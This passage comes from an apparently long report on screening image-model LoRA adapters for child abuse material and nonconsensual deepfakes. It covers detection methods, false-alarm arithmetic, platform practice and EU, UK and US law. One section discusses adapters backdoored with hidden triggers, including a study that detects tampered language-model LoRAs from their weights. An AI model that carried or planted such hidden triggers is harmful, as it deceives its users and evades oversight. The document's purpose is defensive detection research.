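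For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program does this for the 16 matrices that produce the values in cross-attention, and joins the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. A logistic regression classifier then learns to predict the adapter's subject from that list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. All of this runs on an ordinary processor, without loading the image model.

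#### Training on harmless adapters

A classifier needs labelled examples, but a host can't make harmful adapters to supply them, so Africa and colleagues made harmless ones. Their main test used 957 LoRAs, each trained on one concept from one of seven subject groups: faces of a given apparent age, plants and animals of one genus, birds, scenes, objects, textures and types of land cover. They randomized the rank, optimizer and learning rate so that the classifier couldn't succeed by detecting the training settings.

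The results are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The classifier scored 0.945 for birds, meaning it rates a random bird adapter as more bird-like than a random non-bird adapter 94.5 percent of the time. Its average over the seven groups was 0.976.

When the classifier had to name a single subject for each adapter, it was right 76.1 percent of the time, averaged over the groups. The earlier figure does not mean it was 97.6 percent accurate. The classifier confused birds, scenes, textures and genera with one another, and age was the easiest group to recognize.

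Several checks suggest that $u_1$ reflects the subject. With shuffled labels, AUROC fell to 0.50. Predicting the rank, learning rate or optimizer from $u_1$ worked no better than guessing. A classifier given only the overall size of each layer's correction reached 0.850, so size is informative, but less so than direction. Adding the second and third output directions raised the score from 0.979 to 0.985 in a separate comparison, while using the cue direction $v_1$ instead lowered it to 0.822.

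The test that matters most for child abuse material used apparent age as a benign proxy. With 300 LoRAs of adult, youth or child faces, a classifier told the three age groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one collection of synthetic images, so differences between collections can't explain the result.

A useful detector should also not flag files unrelated to its task. Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 unrelated LoRAs, such as ones of birds and scenes. The probability it assigned to the likeliest of the three ages averaged 0.367, close to the one-third that complete uncertainty would give, and never exceeded 0.7, the level the researchers counted as confident. Zero false flags in 627 files is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 percent, which would mean some 300 false flags in a collection the size of the survey.

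The researchers trained another 270 LoRAs on pictures of adults and children mixed in different proportions. The classifier's probability for "child" rose with the share of training pictures that showed children (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfectly matching order). A host could therefore use the score to decide which files to review first.

#### Subjects behind a trigger

To test whether hidden content can be detected from the weights, Africa and colleagues trained 60 LoRAs to associate apparent age only with a trigger, and included harmless pictures in the training so that the LoRAs would otherwise behave normally. They trained another 60 to learn age without a trigger. The classifier identified age with an AUROC of 1.00 in the open group and 0.83 in the hidden group. Within the hidden group, the child class remained the easiest to recognize, at 0.96, and youth was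 the hardest, at 0.68.

The paper wrongly compares its AUROC of 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which is the accuracy of picking one of three ages at random. Chance AUROC is 0.5 however many classes there are, because random scores rank a positive case above a negative one half the time. The result is still well above chance, but by a smaller margin than the paper claims. The youth score of 0.68, from only 60 adapters, is not much better than chance.

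The wording also suggests that the researchers trained and tested the classifier within each group. If so, its training data included adapters with the same kind of trigger as the test adapters, and a host's detector might do worse on kinds of trigger it wasn't trained on.

A host might check only whether a file has a trigger, not what the trigger does. The classifier separated the 60 hidden adapters from the 60 open ones perfectly. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers summarized each LoRA in 20 numbers, which mostly describe how far a few strong directions dominate it, and correctly sorted 50 harmless and 50 tampered adapters for each of three models. But the tampered adapters used the same two types of trigger in training and testing, and the researchers assumed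 that uploaders weren't adapting to the detector. Triggers are also normal in image LoRAs, so a host that flagged every file with a rare trigger word would flag about one in eight of those with detailed records.

Qiu and colleagues use the cue directions to work out what a trigger does. Their method, SCOPE, first tries many prompts without generating pictures and scores each by how closely its encoded words line up with the LoRA's strongest cue directions. It then generates pictures for a short list of prompts, once with the LoRA and once without. A prompt is revealing if the LoRA's pictures resemble one another and differ from the base model's. Searching for a five-letter trigger becomes far less hopeless, because the weights can be used to estimate which prompts are closer to it. SCOPE looks for the main thing that an adapter learned, so it could miss a minor one. Because it generates pictures,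 it also can't be used when an adapter is suspected of producing child abuse material.

### Watching the model's internal activity

Suriyakumar and colleagues attach the LoRA and run the model, but stop short of producing a picture. Their method is called Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped distribution from which diffusion models draw their starting noise. The program feeds the model random noise with no prompt, lets it denoise as usual, and records the activations in chosen layers at every step. It repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results:

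$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $H^{(t)}$ is the list of activations at step $t$. The average $\Phi$ summarizes how the model behaves with the adapter attached, and a simple classifier learns to categorize adapters from $\Phi$. LoRAs with different ranks or layer choices produce lists of the same length, so they are easy to compare.

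The researchers wanted the classifier to respond to an adapter's content rather than to its maker's incidental habits. Among LoRAs for Stable Diffusion XL on Civitai, the median rank was 32 for ordinary subjects and 64 for sexual ones, so a classifier can do fairly well using size alone. When the researchers removed differences in size from the test adapters, the AUROC of a classifier based on raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the AUROC with Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

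Gaussian probing was also tested on LoRAs trained on two different sets of harmless pictures. A detector that responds only to sexual content should be unable to tell these LoRAs apart. Gaussian probing could barely tell them apart for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but for Stable Diffusion XL it responded to both the content and the dataset.

#### A test on real harmful adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested the method on LoRAs that people had made to generate child sexual abuse material. The set contained 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Authorized organizations held these files throughout, and the researchers trained none of them. The classifier's task was to separate them from roughly 1,000 LoRAs from Civitai, some with ordinary subjects and some with adult sexual content.

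It identified every harmful adapter for all three models. For the two Stable Diffusion models, it wrongly flagged under 1 percent of the ordinary LoRAs. For FLUX.1-dev, it flagged 4.21 percent of ordinary LoRAs and 1.90 percent of those with adult content. The researchers suggest that some of the flagged adult LoRAs might have been trained on illegal images, which would make those flags correct.

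This result goes beyond benign proxies and is the best evidence that screening can work on the material that matters most, but the samples are small. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 85 percent, and even 74 out of 74 only rules out rates below about 96 percent. The harmful files also came from different sources than the Civitai ones, so the classifier may partly be detecting differences in how the two groups of makers work. The paper sensibly withholds details of the files to avoid helping anyone find them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking that possibility. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the groups are separable in their data, and don't claim near-perfect detection in use. Three of the researchers work at Thorn, a child-safety organization that may help hosts deploy the method.

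### Accuracy and cost

Africa and colleagues ran both methods on their own harmless adapters. Reading the weights did better than Gaussian probing on age, with an AUROC of 0.993 compared with 0.967, and much better on genus, with 0.987 compared with 0.860. Probing did better on the seven-subject test, with 0.986 compared with 0.976, and was stronger on birds, scenes and textures.

The comparison may be a little unfair to Gaussian probing. Africa and colleagues recorded activations only from the middle of the network, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results only by combining several layers.

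Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. On 860 adapters, three ways of combining the methods gave AUROCs between 0.993 and 0.995, up from 0.986. This reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 1.4 percent to between 0.5 and 0.7 percent. The accuracy of naming a single subject, averaged over the groups, rose to between 87.9 and 90.1 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for the weights alone and 81.6 percent for probing alone. One of the three ways takes the answer of whichever method is more confident about a given file, which can beat both methods only if they make partly different mistakes.

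They differ greatly in cost. Gaussian probing at full strength used 1,024 samples of noise and 30 steps for each, which is

$$1{,}024\times30=30{,}720$$

runs of the denoising network per adapter, roughly the work of denoising a thousand pictures. For all 63,288 LoRAs in the survey, that would be about 1.9 billion runs. Fewer samples may be enough, since the test on harmful FLUX.1-dev adapters used only four, or 120 runs each. Reading the weights requires no runs at all. A host could read the weights of every upload and keep Gaussian probing for the files with high or uncertain scores.

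Reading only the weights also avoids a legal question when an adapter is suspected of producing child abuse material. Gaussian probing produces a denoised latent that a decoder could turn into a picture. Nobody decodes it, and without a prompt it may show nothing in particular, but a host would want legal advice before assuming that creating it is legal.

#### Checking for a particular person

Neither classifier can detect a person it wasn't trained on. If someone complains that a LoRA imitates her, the host needs to test for her specifically. PAIA, a method proposed by Yuan and colleagues, takes about ten pictures of the person, adds noise to them, and has the model predict the noise with and without the LoRA. A LoRA that has learned her face should reduce the error more on her pictures than on pictures of other people. A program trained on the differences in error for 100 unrelated pictures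 then decides whether hers are unusual.

The tester doesn't know the trigger, so PAIA limits the influence of the prompt. It leaves out the LoRA's changes to the cross-attention layers while the picture is still very noisy, which is when the prompt matters most. PAIA found 94 percent in the celebrity test where simple sampling found 6 percent, and its overall accuracy was 92 percent. It also exceeded 90 percent on 690 models from Civitai. The paper gives two timings for one check, 54 and 483 seconds, both shorter than those of the prompt-searching programs.

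PAIA is better suited to investigating complaints than to routine screening. Even at 54 seconds per celebrity, testing one upload against a list of 1,000 would take 15 hours. PAIA also needs pictures of whatever it is used to detect, so Suriyakumar and colleagues rule it out for child abuse material.

| Method | Question it can answer | What the host must supply | Generates images? |
|---|---|---|---|
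| Leading singular vectors | Which known subject does this LoRA resemble? | Labelled, harmless LoRAs for the same base model | No, and it never runs the model |
| Gaussian probing | The same | Labelled LoRAs for the same base model | No, but it runs the model |
| PAIA | Has this LoRA learned this person or character? | About ten pictures of the person or character | No |
| SCOPE | What is the main thing this LoRA learned? | Only the LoRA and its base model | Yes, for a short list of prompts |

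### Where the evidence runs out

The Institute's method has been tested only on benign proxies. Child abuse material combines a child's apparent age with sexual content, so age alone is not enough to identify it. A perfect age detector would also flag a storybook illustrator's LoRA of a child character and a parent's LoRA of a daughter, which a host may want to allow. The host would have to add a detector for sexual content, and nobody has shown that two such detectors can recognize an adapter that combines the two. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested for the combination, but only in single adapters trained directly on it. Neither method would flag a pair of LoRAs if one harmless-looking LoRA supplied a child's likeness and the other supplied sexual content.

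The age detector may also depend on where its training pictures came from. Africa and colleagues had bird pictures from two collections. A detector trained on both scored 0.957, but one trained on the first and tested on the second scored 0.77, and the reverse test gave 0.85. They didn't report a similar test for faces. They did apply the age classifier to 100 harmless LoRAs of people, and it wasn't confident about any of them. They count this as a success because those LoRAs had no age label. But the people in them do have ages, so the result could also mean that the detector can't tell an adult's LoRA from a child's outside its own collection, which would make it of little use.

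Each base model needs its own detector because the layers differ in number and size. The approach also worked well on Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell, with AUROCs of 0.997 and 1.000 on the seven-subject test and 0.987 and 0.978 on age. This matters because most of the detailed findings come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which few of the surveyed LoRAs were made for. The FLUX, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 families together account for 91 percent of the LoRAs with a recorded base model. Three detectors might not cover all of these LoRAs, because each family contains several models and the researchers tested one from each.

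The standard version of the method reads only cross-attention layers in the Stable Diffusion models, but about a fifth of the surveyed LoRAs with identifiable layers change no attention layers. For these, a host can build a second detector that reads the feed-forward and projection layers. This approach gave an AUROC of 0.998 in a small test with 120 adapters and four subjects.

Africa and colleagues also did not test LoRAs that change only the text encoder. In their survey, 49.5 percent of the LoRAs with detailed records involved training the text encoder, though probably alongside other layers in most cases. Suriyakumar and colleagues did test LoRAs that change only the text encoder, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. Probing only the denoising network missed them, and probing both parts increased the share of sexual LoRAs found by 28 percentage points. A host that relies on reading weights should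 therefore use Gaussian probing on any file with text-encoder changes, at least until someone tests weight reading, which needs less computation, on such files.

#### Other kinds of adapter

These methods are all for LoRAs. There is very little published work on screening the other kinds.

A Textual Inversion file has no $\Delta W$, so a host can't screen it by decomposing one. The closest work to a screening method is *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023), which describes a safeguard that a file's maker adds before publishing it. If a user combines the learned word with a censored one, the model generates a preset image instead. This helps a responsible maker limit misuse, but a host can't use it to find out what a stranger's file contains. In principle, PAIA's comparison of errors could work with a learned word in place of a LoRA, but its tests cover only LoRAs.

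Unlike an adapter, a DreamBooth model saved in full doesn't store the change separately from the original weights. A host that knows the base model could subtract its weights and apply the same decomposition to the difference. This is a sensible idea, but it needs testing, because a full fine-tune isn't limited to a low rank and its main direction may be less distinct. *SpectralCanary* (2026) shows that fully fine-tuned models retain detectable traces of their training data. Among Stable Diffusion 1.5 models trained on Pokémon pictures, its method detected 91.7 percent of those that had used a protected dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But the method only detects the use of a particular dataset whose owner has prepared for the check, and it can't identify the subject of an unknown dataset.

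There seems to be no published method for screening ControlNets. For a general-purpose ControlNet, checking the guide images is more useful than screening the ControlNet itself. But for now, a host would have to judge one trained for a narrow harmful purpose by its description and, where lawful, its output.

### From flags to decisions

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful files are rare. For example, a host might have 63,288 adapters, the number in the survey, of which 0.5 percent are harmful. Its detector might catch 90 percent of those and wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true share of harmful files on any large site.

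The host has about 316 harmful adapters and 62,972 others. The detector flags

$$316\times0.90\approx285\qquad\text{and}\qquad62{,}972\times0.02\approx1{,}259$$

of them respectively. That makes 1,544 flags in total, of which

$$\frac{285}{285+1{,}259}\approx18\text{ percent}$$

are right. The detector also misses about 32 harmful adapters. If the host deleted every flagged file automatically, it would remove more than four innocent ones for each harmful one.

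A host needs to know how many harmful files a detector catches at a false-alarm rate the host can tolerate, and small changes in that rate have a large effect. The AUROC can't predict how many will be caught because it isn't tied to a particular threshold.

| Version of the example | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 285 | 1,259 | 18% |
| False alarms at 0.5 percent | 285 | 315 | 47% |
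| False alarms at 4.21 percent, as for ordinary FLUX.1-dev LoRAs | 285 | 2,651 | 10% |
| Only 0.05 percent of files harmful | 28 | 1,265 | 2% |
| A file must fail two independent detectors with the original rates | 256 | 25 | 91% |

The last row shows that adding a second detector reduces false alarms but raises the number of missed adapters from 32 to about 60. The row also understates the false alarms that would remain, because weight reading and Gaussian probing make some of the same mistakes. A harmless file that one wrongly flags is more likely than usual to be flagged by the other.

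A flag is therefore a reason to hold a file for human review. At 15 minutes each, 1,544 reviews would take 386 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work for one person. A host with too few reviewers for this can review the highest-scoring files first, or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

The reviewer needs evidence besides the score. For a suspected LoRA of a real person, the reviewer can compare the description with the training records, generate a few images, or run PAIA if the person has complained and supplied photographs. For suspected child abuse material, the reviewer can't generate anything, and four out of five flags in the example are wrong. The reviewer therefore has to rely much more on the score from a different detector, the training records and the uploader's other files, and the host needs an arrangement with an organization that may lawfully examine the file.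 Keeping the file off the site until that examination may delay an innocent uploader, but it is easier to justify than a ban or an accusation.

The uploader's other files can be particularly informative because a small number of accounts supply most adapters. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 2 percent, an innocent account with ten uploads would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting three or more. In practice, someone who makes ten LoRAs of storybook children could easily get ten false flags. A reviewer should therefore check whether the flagged files share an innocent subject before treating the number of flags as evidence.

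Review also lets the host measure the detector's precision on the site's own uploads, a figure it can't get from a paper. Precision is the share of flags that reviewers uphold. Misses are harder to count. In the example, about one unflagged file in 2,000 is harmful, so random checks of unflagged files would seldom find one. It takes less work to pass harmless test adapters with known subjects, including some with triggers, through the same process as ordinary uploads and count how many the detector catches.

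## Running a hosting site or image service within the law

Once reviewers confirm that an uploaded adapter is harmful, the host has to stop people from finding it, downloading it or uploading it again. A generation service can do more, because it runs the model and handles every prompt and picture. The law treats hosts and generation services differently, so a company that does both needs to know which rules apply to each.

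### What a host can control

A host can't recall downloaded copies, so it should act before publication if it can. It can ask every uploader whether the adapter depicts a real person and, if so, require evidence that the person agreed. It can also run weight-space screening on each upload and keep high-scoring files private until someone reviews them.

For files already on the site, the host's quickest measure is to hide search results for certain names and tags while reviewers work through the files. People can still reach the files through direct links, such as those in the forum guides that Medeiros and colleagues followed.

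When a host removes an adapter, it should also remove the sample images and any open requests for the same person. It then has to recognize the file if someone uploads it again, usually by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so the site can check each upload against a list of hashes of removed files almost instantly. Hosts could share these lists without sharing the adapters themselves.

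A hash only finds exact copies. To find a copy that someone has saved in a different form, a host could compare the corrections that two LoRAs make to the same layer:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\langle \Delta W_1,\Delta W_2\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W_1\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_2\rVert}$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The denominator divides out their sizes, so a file scores 1 against itself and against a copy at half strength. Unrelated corrections should usually score near zero, because nothing makes them point in the same direction. A host would need to test the score on its own uploads before setting a threshold. This method also wouldn't match two LoRAs of the same person by different makers, so it can't replace screening.

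A small group supplies most of the files, so the host should also suspend repeat offenders. Suspended users can open new accounts, but the host can limit how many files a new account may publish before a reviewer has looked at one.

### What a generation service can add

A service decides which adapters it loads. The safest policy is a list of approved files, identified by hash, each of which reviewers have tested on the service's own base model. Combinations are harder to test. With 200 approved adapters there are

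$$\frac{200\times199}{2}=19{,}900$$

possible pairs, before anyone varies their strengths. A service can allow only one adapter at a time, or accept that it will have to catch some bad combinations by checking the pictures.

An output filter on the operator's machine keeps working when a customer loads an adapter. Write $G$ for the image model, $\Delta$ for the adapter's changes and $c$ for the encoded prompt. The filter $F$ gives each picture a risk score, and the service sends the picture only if the score is below some limit $k$:

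$$x=G(\theta+\Delta,\,c),\qquad \text{send } x \text{ only if } F(x)<k$$

The adapter changes the picture $x$. It doesn't change $F$, which is a separate program with its own weights, or the line of code that compares the score with $k$. Someone running the same software at home can delete that line. (This assumes that an adapter file contains only numbers. Some older file formats can also carry program code, so a service should refuse them.)

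A filter may let through far more unsafe pictures when a customer uses an adapter, even if it catches the same share of them. Suppose it catches 95 percent, and the base model produces one unsafe picture in a thousand. Out of 100,000 pictures, 100 are unsafe and 5 get through. If an adapter makes 40 percent of the pictures unsafe, the same filter lets through 2,000, or 400 times as many. The catch rate could also fall if the adapter produces pictures in a style unlike those used to train the filter. A service that accepts customers' adapters therefore can't rely on tests of its filter with the base model alone.

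Adapters weaken prompt filters more, because a filter that looks for forbidden words won't catch an invented trigger word. The service can still use the prompt as a clue, especially if it knows the adapter's triggers, but it needs to check every generated picture. It should also check any photograph a customer uploads for editing.

In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Civitai's online generator and found that people could misuse ordinary LoRAs there to make content the site claimed to prevent. They published a few examples but no failure rate.

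### LoRAShield: protecting a legitimate adapter

The people who made those LoRAs had done nothing wrong. Someone might share a LoRA of her own face for harmless portraits and then find that strangers are using it to make sexual or violent images. LoRAShield is meant for people in her position. She tells the platform which concepts she doesn't want combined with her likeness, and the platform edits the adapter before publishing it, without needing her photographs.

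Suppose the owner doesn't want her portraits to show a necklace, a harmless concept that the researchers also used. The program changes the LoRA so that "necklace" produces the response that an acceptable word would have produced. In the notation used earlier, and with the adapter at full strength, it lowers

$$L=\lVert (W+\Delta\hat W)\,c_t-(W+\Delta W)\,c_s\rVert^2+\eta\,\lVert \Delta\hat W-\Delta W\rVert^2$$

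$W$ is a cross-attention matrix in the base model, $\Delta W$ is the original LoRA's correction and $\Delta\hat W$ is the edited correction. The unwanted word is $c_t$ and the acceptable word is $c_s$. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, keeps the edited LoRA close to the original.

In a layer with two numbers, let $c_s=(1,0)$ and $c_t=(0,1)$, and suppose that the base model and LoRA together pass both inputs through unchanged. If we ignore the second term, the edit needs to produce

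$$W+\Delta\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both words now give $(1,0)$. For this to happen, the edited LoRA has to cancel the base model's response to "necklace" as well as its own. Without this LoRA, the base model can still draw necklaces, but it can't draw the owner.

An edit for one word might fail on another word with the same meaning. Chen and colleagues therefore ask a language model for five synonyms and five opposites of the unwanted concept, and use these in the loss. They also search for small weight changes that make the loss's first term as large as possible, and train the edit to work despite them. They do this instead of searching through nearby wordings because it takes less computation. A singular value decomposition then compresses the result back to the LoRA's original rank.

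The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular models derived from it. They erased nudity from two style LoRAs, one for 3D rendering and one for pixel art. A nudity detector's average score over the six combinations fell from 0.58 to 0.08. Pictures matched prompts that didn't mention the unwanted concept about as well as before. Each edit took 12 to 18 seconds, so one graphics processor could handle 100,000 adapters in about 16 days.

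The evidence on gore is weaker. The researchers erased "bloody" for LoRAs of a cat and a public figure, and used CLIP to measure how closely the pictures matched the concept. The scores fell by 1.4 to 3.0 points, from about 14, compared with 3.7 to 7.2 points for nudity. They used no separate detector for gore, and it is hard to tell how much a two-point drop changes the look of a picture.

Chen and colleagues also combined a style LoRA with five others, one at a time. With the edited version, the nudity score never rose above 0.08. But the unedited version scored 0.10 or less in three of the five combinations, so there was little for the edit to prevent in those cases. The edited LoRA also scored lower than the unedited one under four methods of writing deceptive prompts.

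The paper's experiments don't cover further training of the edited LoRA. This is a serious gap, because fine-tuning brought erased concepts back in base models and the researchers assume that the attacker has full control of the edited file. The protection also weakens if someone attaches the LoRA at low strength, though the images then also look less like the owner. An edit designed around one base model's weights may not work well with another's.

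LoRAShield depends on a cooperative owner who can predict what others might do with the LoRA. It doesn't help against an adapter made for a harmful purpose, or a LoRA made of someone without their consent. A host could still offer it to people who upload LoRAs of themselves, as long as the host doesn't promise that the edit is permanent.

### What Civitai and Hugging Face have done

Civitai banned models and images of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the change to pressure from payment processors, which suggests that they can change a host's policy faster than years of complaints can. Old requests for deepfakes reportedly remained visible on the site after the ban. Even when a request is closed to new entries, visitors can still see whose likeness others wanted and which files they made.

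404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about 15 percent of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, although the two groups may not overlap completely. The models probably lost some users in the move, but a ban by one host doesn't remove a file from circulation. Hosts could have used a shared list of hashes to block any exact copies.

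Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without the subject's consent. When Transformer asked about the models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company's head of communications replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it. She didn't answer when asked whether the company looked for such files itself or waited for reports.

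#### The AI Forensics audit

The most detailed study of Hugging Face's safeguards came a year later from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The three-part study, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), examined Spaces, which are small apps that let visitors run a model in a web browser.

In the first, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative task and had a language model read the code. Of the Spaces that produced images or video, only 3 percent had code to check the output. None checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. This method would miss a filter that runs elsewhere, for example at an outside company whose model the Space calls. The report acknowledges that the language model may also have misread some of the code.

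The second part tested nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a short, undisguised request to undress her. Seven complied. Because the request was undisguised, the result shows how these models respond to an ordinary user. A test of nine models with one prompt is too small to estimate a failure rate for the whole site.

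For the third part, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded visitors' requests and always returned an error message instead of an image. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73 percent as sexual, and 83 percent of those were requests to undress or sexualize the person in the picture. About 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or roughly 53, concerned a minor.

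Bouchaud and Semenzin call the sexual share a lower bound for such Spaces because they hadn't advertised theirs for adult content. It may not be one, since someone who got an error might have tried again in different words, and people whose requests other tools had refused might have been more likely to try an unfamiliar Space. The study also couldn't establish how many of the pictures showed real people.

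These were editing tools, and the audit didn't test adapters separately. An editing model needs only one photograph, so a user doesn't have to find or train a LoRA of the victim. That probably explains why recognizable people made up only 3.6 percent of requests, while most known LoRA targets are famous. A host that removed every LoRA of a real person would not reduce this kind of abuse.

Bouchaud and Semenzin sent their findings to Hugging Face before publication and incorporated some of its feedback. Two days after publication, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask what review the company had applied to such Spaces before they went public. In August, a follow-up on the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face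 and found some Spaces that could. This suggests a host could do the same, though the page gives no error rates.

#### The case for open hosting

Hosts have reasons not to restrict everything. An image editor that can undress someone can also remove a background or restore a damaged photograph, and many of the audited requests were for edits like these. Public files also help defenders. AI Forensics could check the Spaces for filters because their code was open, which an outsider can't do with a closed commercial app. Strict rules on one site may also send people to places that nobody monitors.

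AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, made a related argument while the European Union was drafting its ban. It wanted open-source providers protected from liability for other people's misuse of their work, provided they take reasonable precautions and their tools don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face executives have gone further, writing that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole", as Transformer reported.

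AlgorithmWatch's argument is convincing for a developer who has released a model and no longer controls it, but much weaker for a Space, which is an app running on Hugging Face's machines. When Hugging Face runs a Space, it is closer to a generation service than a library, and it could require a filter before the app goes live. Researchers could still download the model and study it themselves.

### The European Union's ban

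*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

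A provider, meaning whoever puts a system on the EU market, breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make this material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must address foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that people observe or report. The regulation's introduction gives examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on complaints.

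For an open model, a lot depends on whether attaching a LoRA is a "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. Training a LoRA takes some skill and changes how the model works, which suggests it could qualify, but downloading a finished one and selecting it from a menu takes almost no skill. A developer would be unwise to assume it has no responsibility for what adapters do, particularly if adapters that restore sexual content are already popular for its earlier models.

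The regulation requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the particular system, and its introduction mentions open-source release as a factor. A company that runs its model through a website can fairly be expected to do more, such as tracking how people misuse it. An open licence still doesn't exempt a system from the AI Act's bans, and fines for breaking them can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

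It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who uploads an adapter. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models, and that the new bans concern systems. A LoRA can't generate anything without a base model, so its maker could argue that it isn't a system. A Space that lets users run the two together almost certainly is one. Its creator is probably the provider, but a host that presents the app as its own could also be one. The ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and storing an adapter for download fits less clearly into these categories. Courts or regulators will have to settle these points.

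Users break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement applies this rule to "deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting for personal, non-professional purposes. Making such images at home is therefore mainly a matter for national criminal law. As Bouchaud and Semenzin explain, a 2024 EU directive requires member countries to criminalize producing sexual deepfakes and then making them public.

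The ban on intimate images is narrower than the goal of the company in our example, which wants to prevent all photorealistic sexual content. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or sexual images of people who don't exist. Meeting the company's goal would bring it much closer to compliance, but child abuse material needs separate attention because the ban on it isn't limited to realistic images of identifiable people.

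### The United Kingdom's offences

British law applies to the tool more directly. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which plainly covers a LoRA made for this purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

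Sections 73 and 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* create matching offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland. Scotland's version covers photographs and realistic imitations of them, while the other two also cover some non-photographic images, such as drawings.

None of these three offences was in force as of the official text dated 25 August 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, but Data Law Online, a legal training provider, noted that many of its offences still needed regulations to bring them into force. A host should check for those regulations before relying on any date. Making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal, so the delay affects only the offence covering tools.

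Once the offence comes into force, a host won't commit it by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removed it or blocked access after finding out. A separate, stricter defence to possession or supply requires the person to prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they held. A high screening score might well count as cause to suspect, even if most flags turn out to be wrong. A host should therefore block access as soon as a file is flagged for this material and get legal advice on keeping it for review. This applies even if the host screens only the weights, because it still has the file.

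Company officers can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Another new offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. It wouldn't apply to a host that was merely careless.

The Act also deals with images of adults. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* summary lists a new offence that targets tools for generating intimate images and applies to individuals and companies. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, the Act covers making, adapting and supplying generators. Osborne Clarke also describes a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply. Operators need to check the start date of each provision.

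Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. A user who posts a request for such an image could therefore commit an offence even if nobody fulfils it.

UK rules now in force also require certain services where users share content to register with the National Crime Agency and report child abuse material they have detected, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. A site should find out whether the rules cover it before it first detects such material, because staff will need a procedure to follow.

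### The United States' Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from genuine pictures. When the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or was intended to. Separate rules apply to images of minors.

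Since 19 May 2026, platforms built around users' content have also had to accept requests to remove such images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

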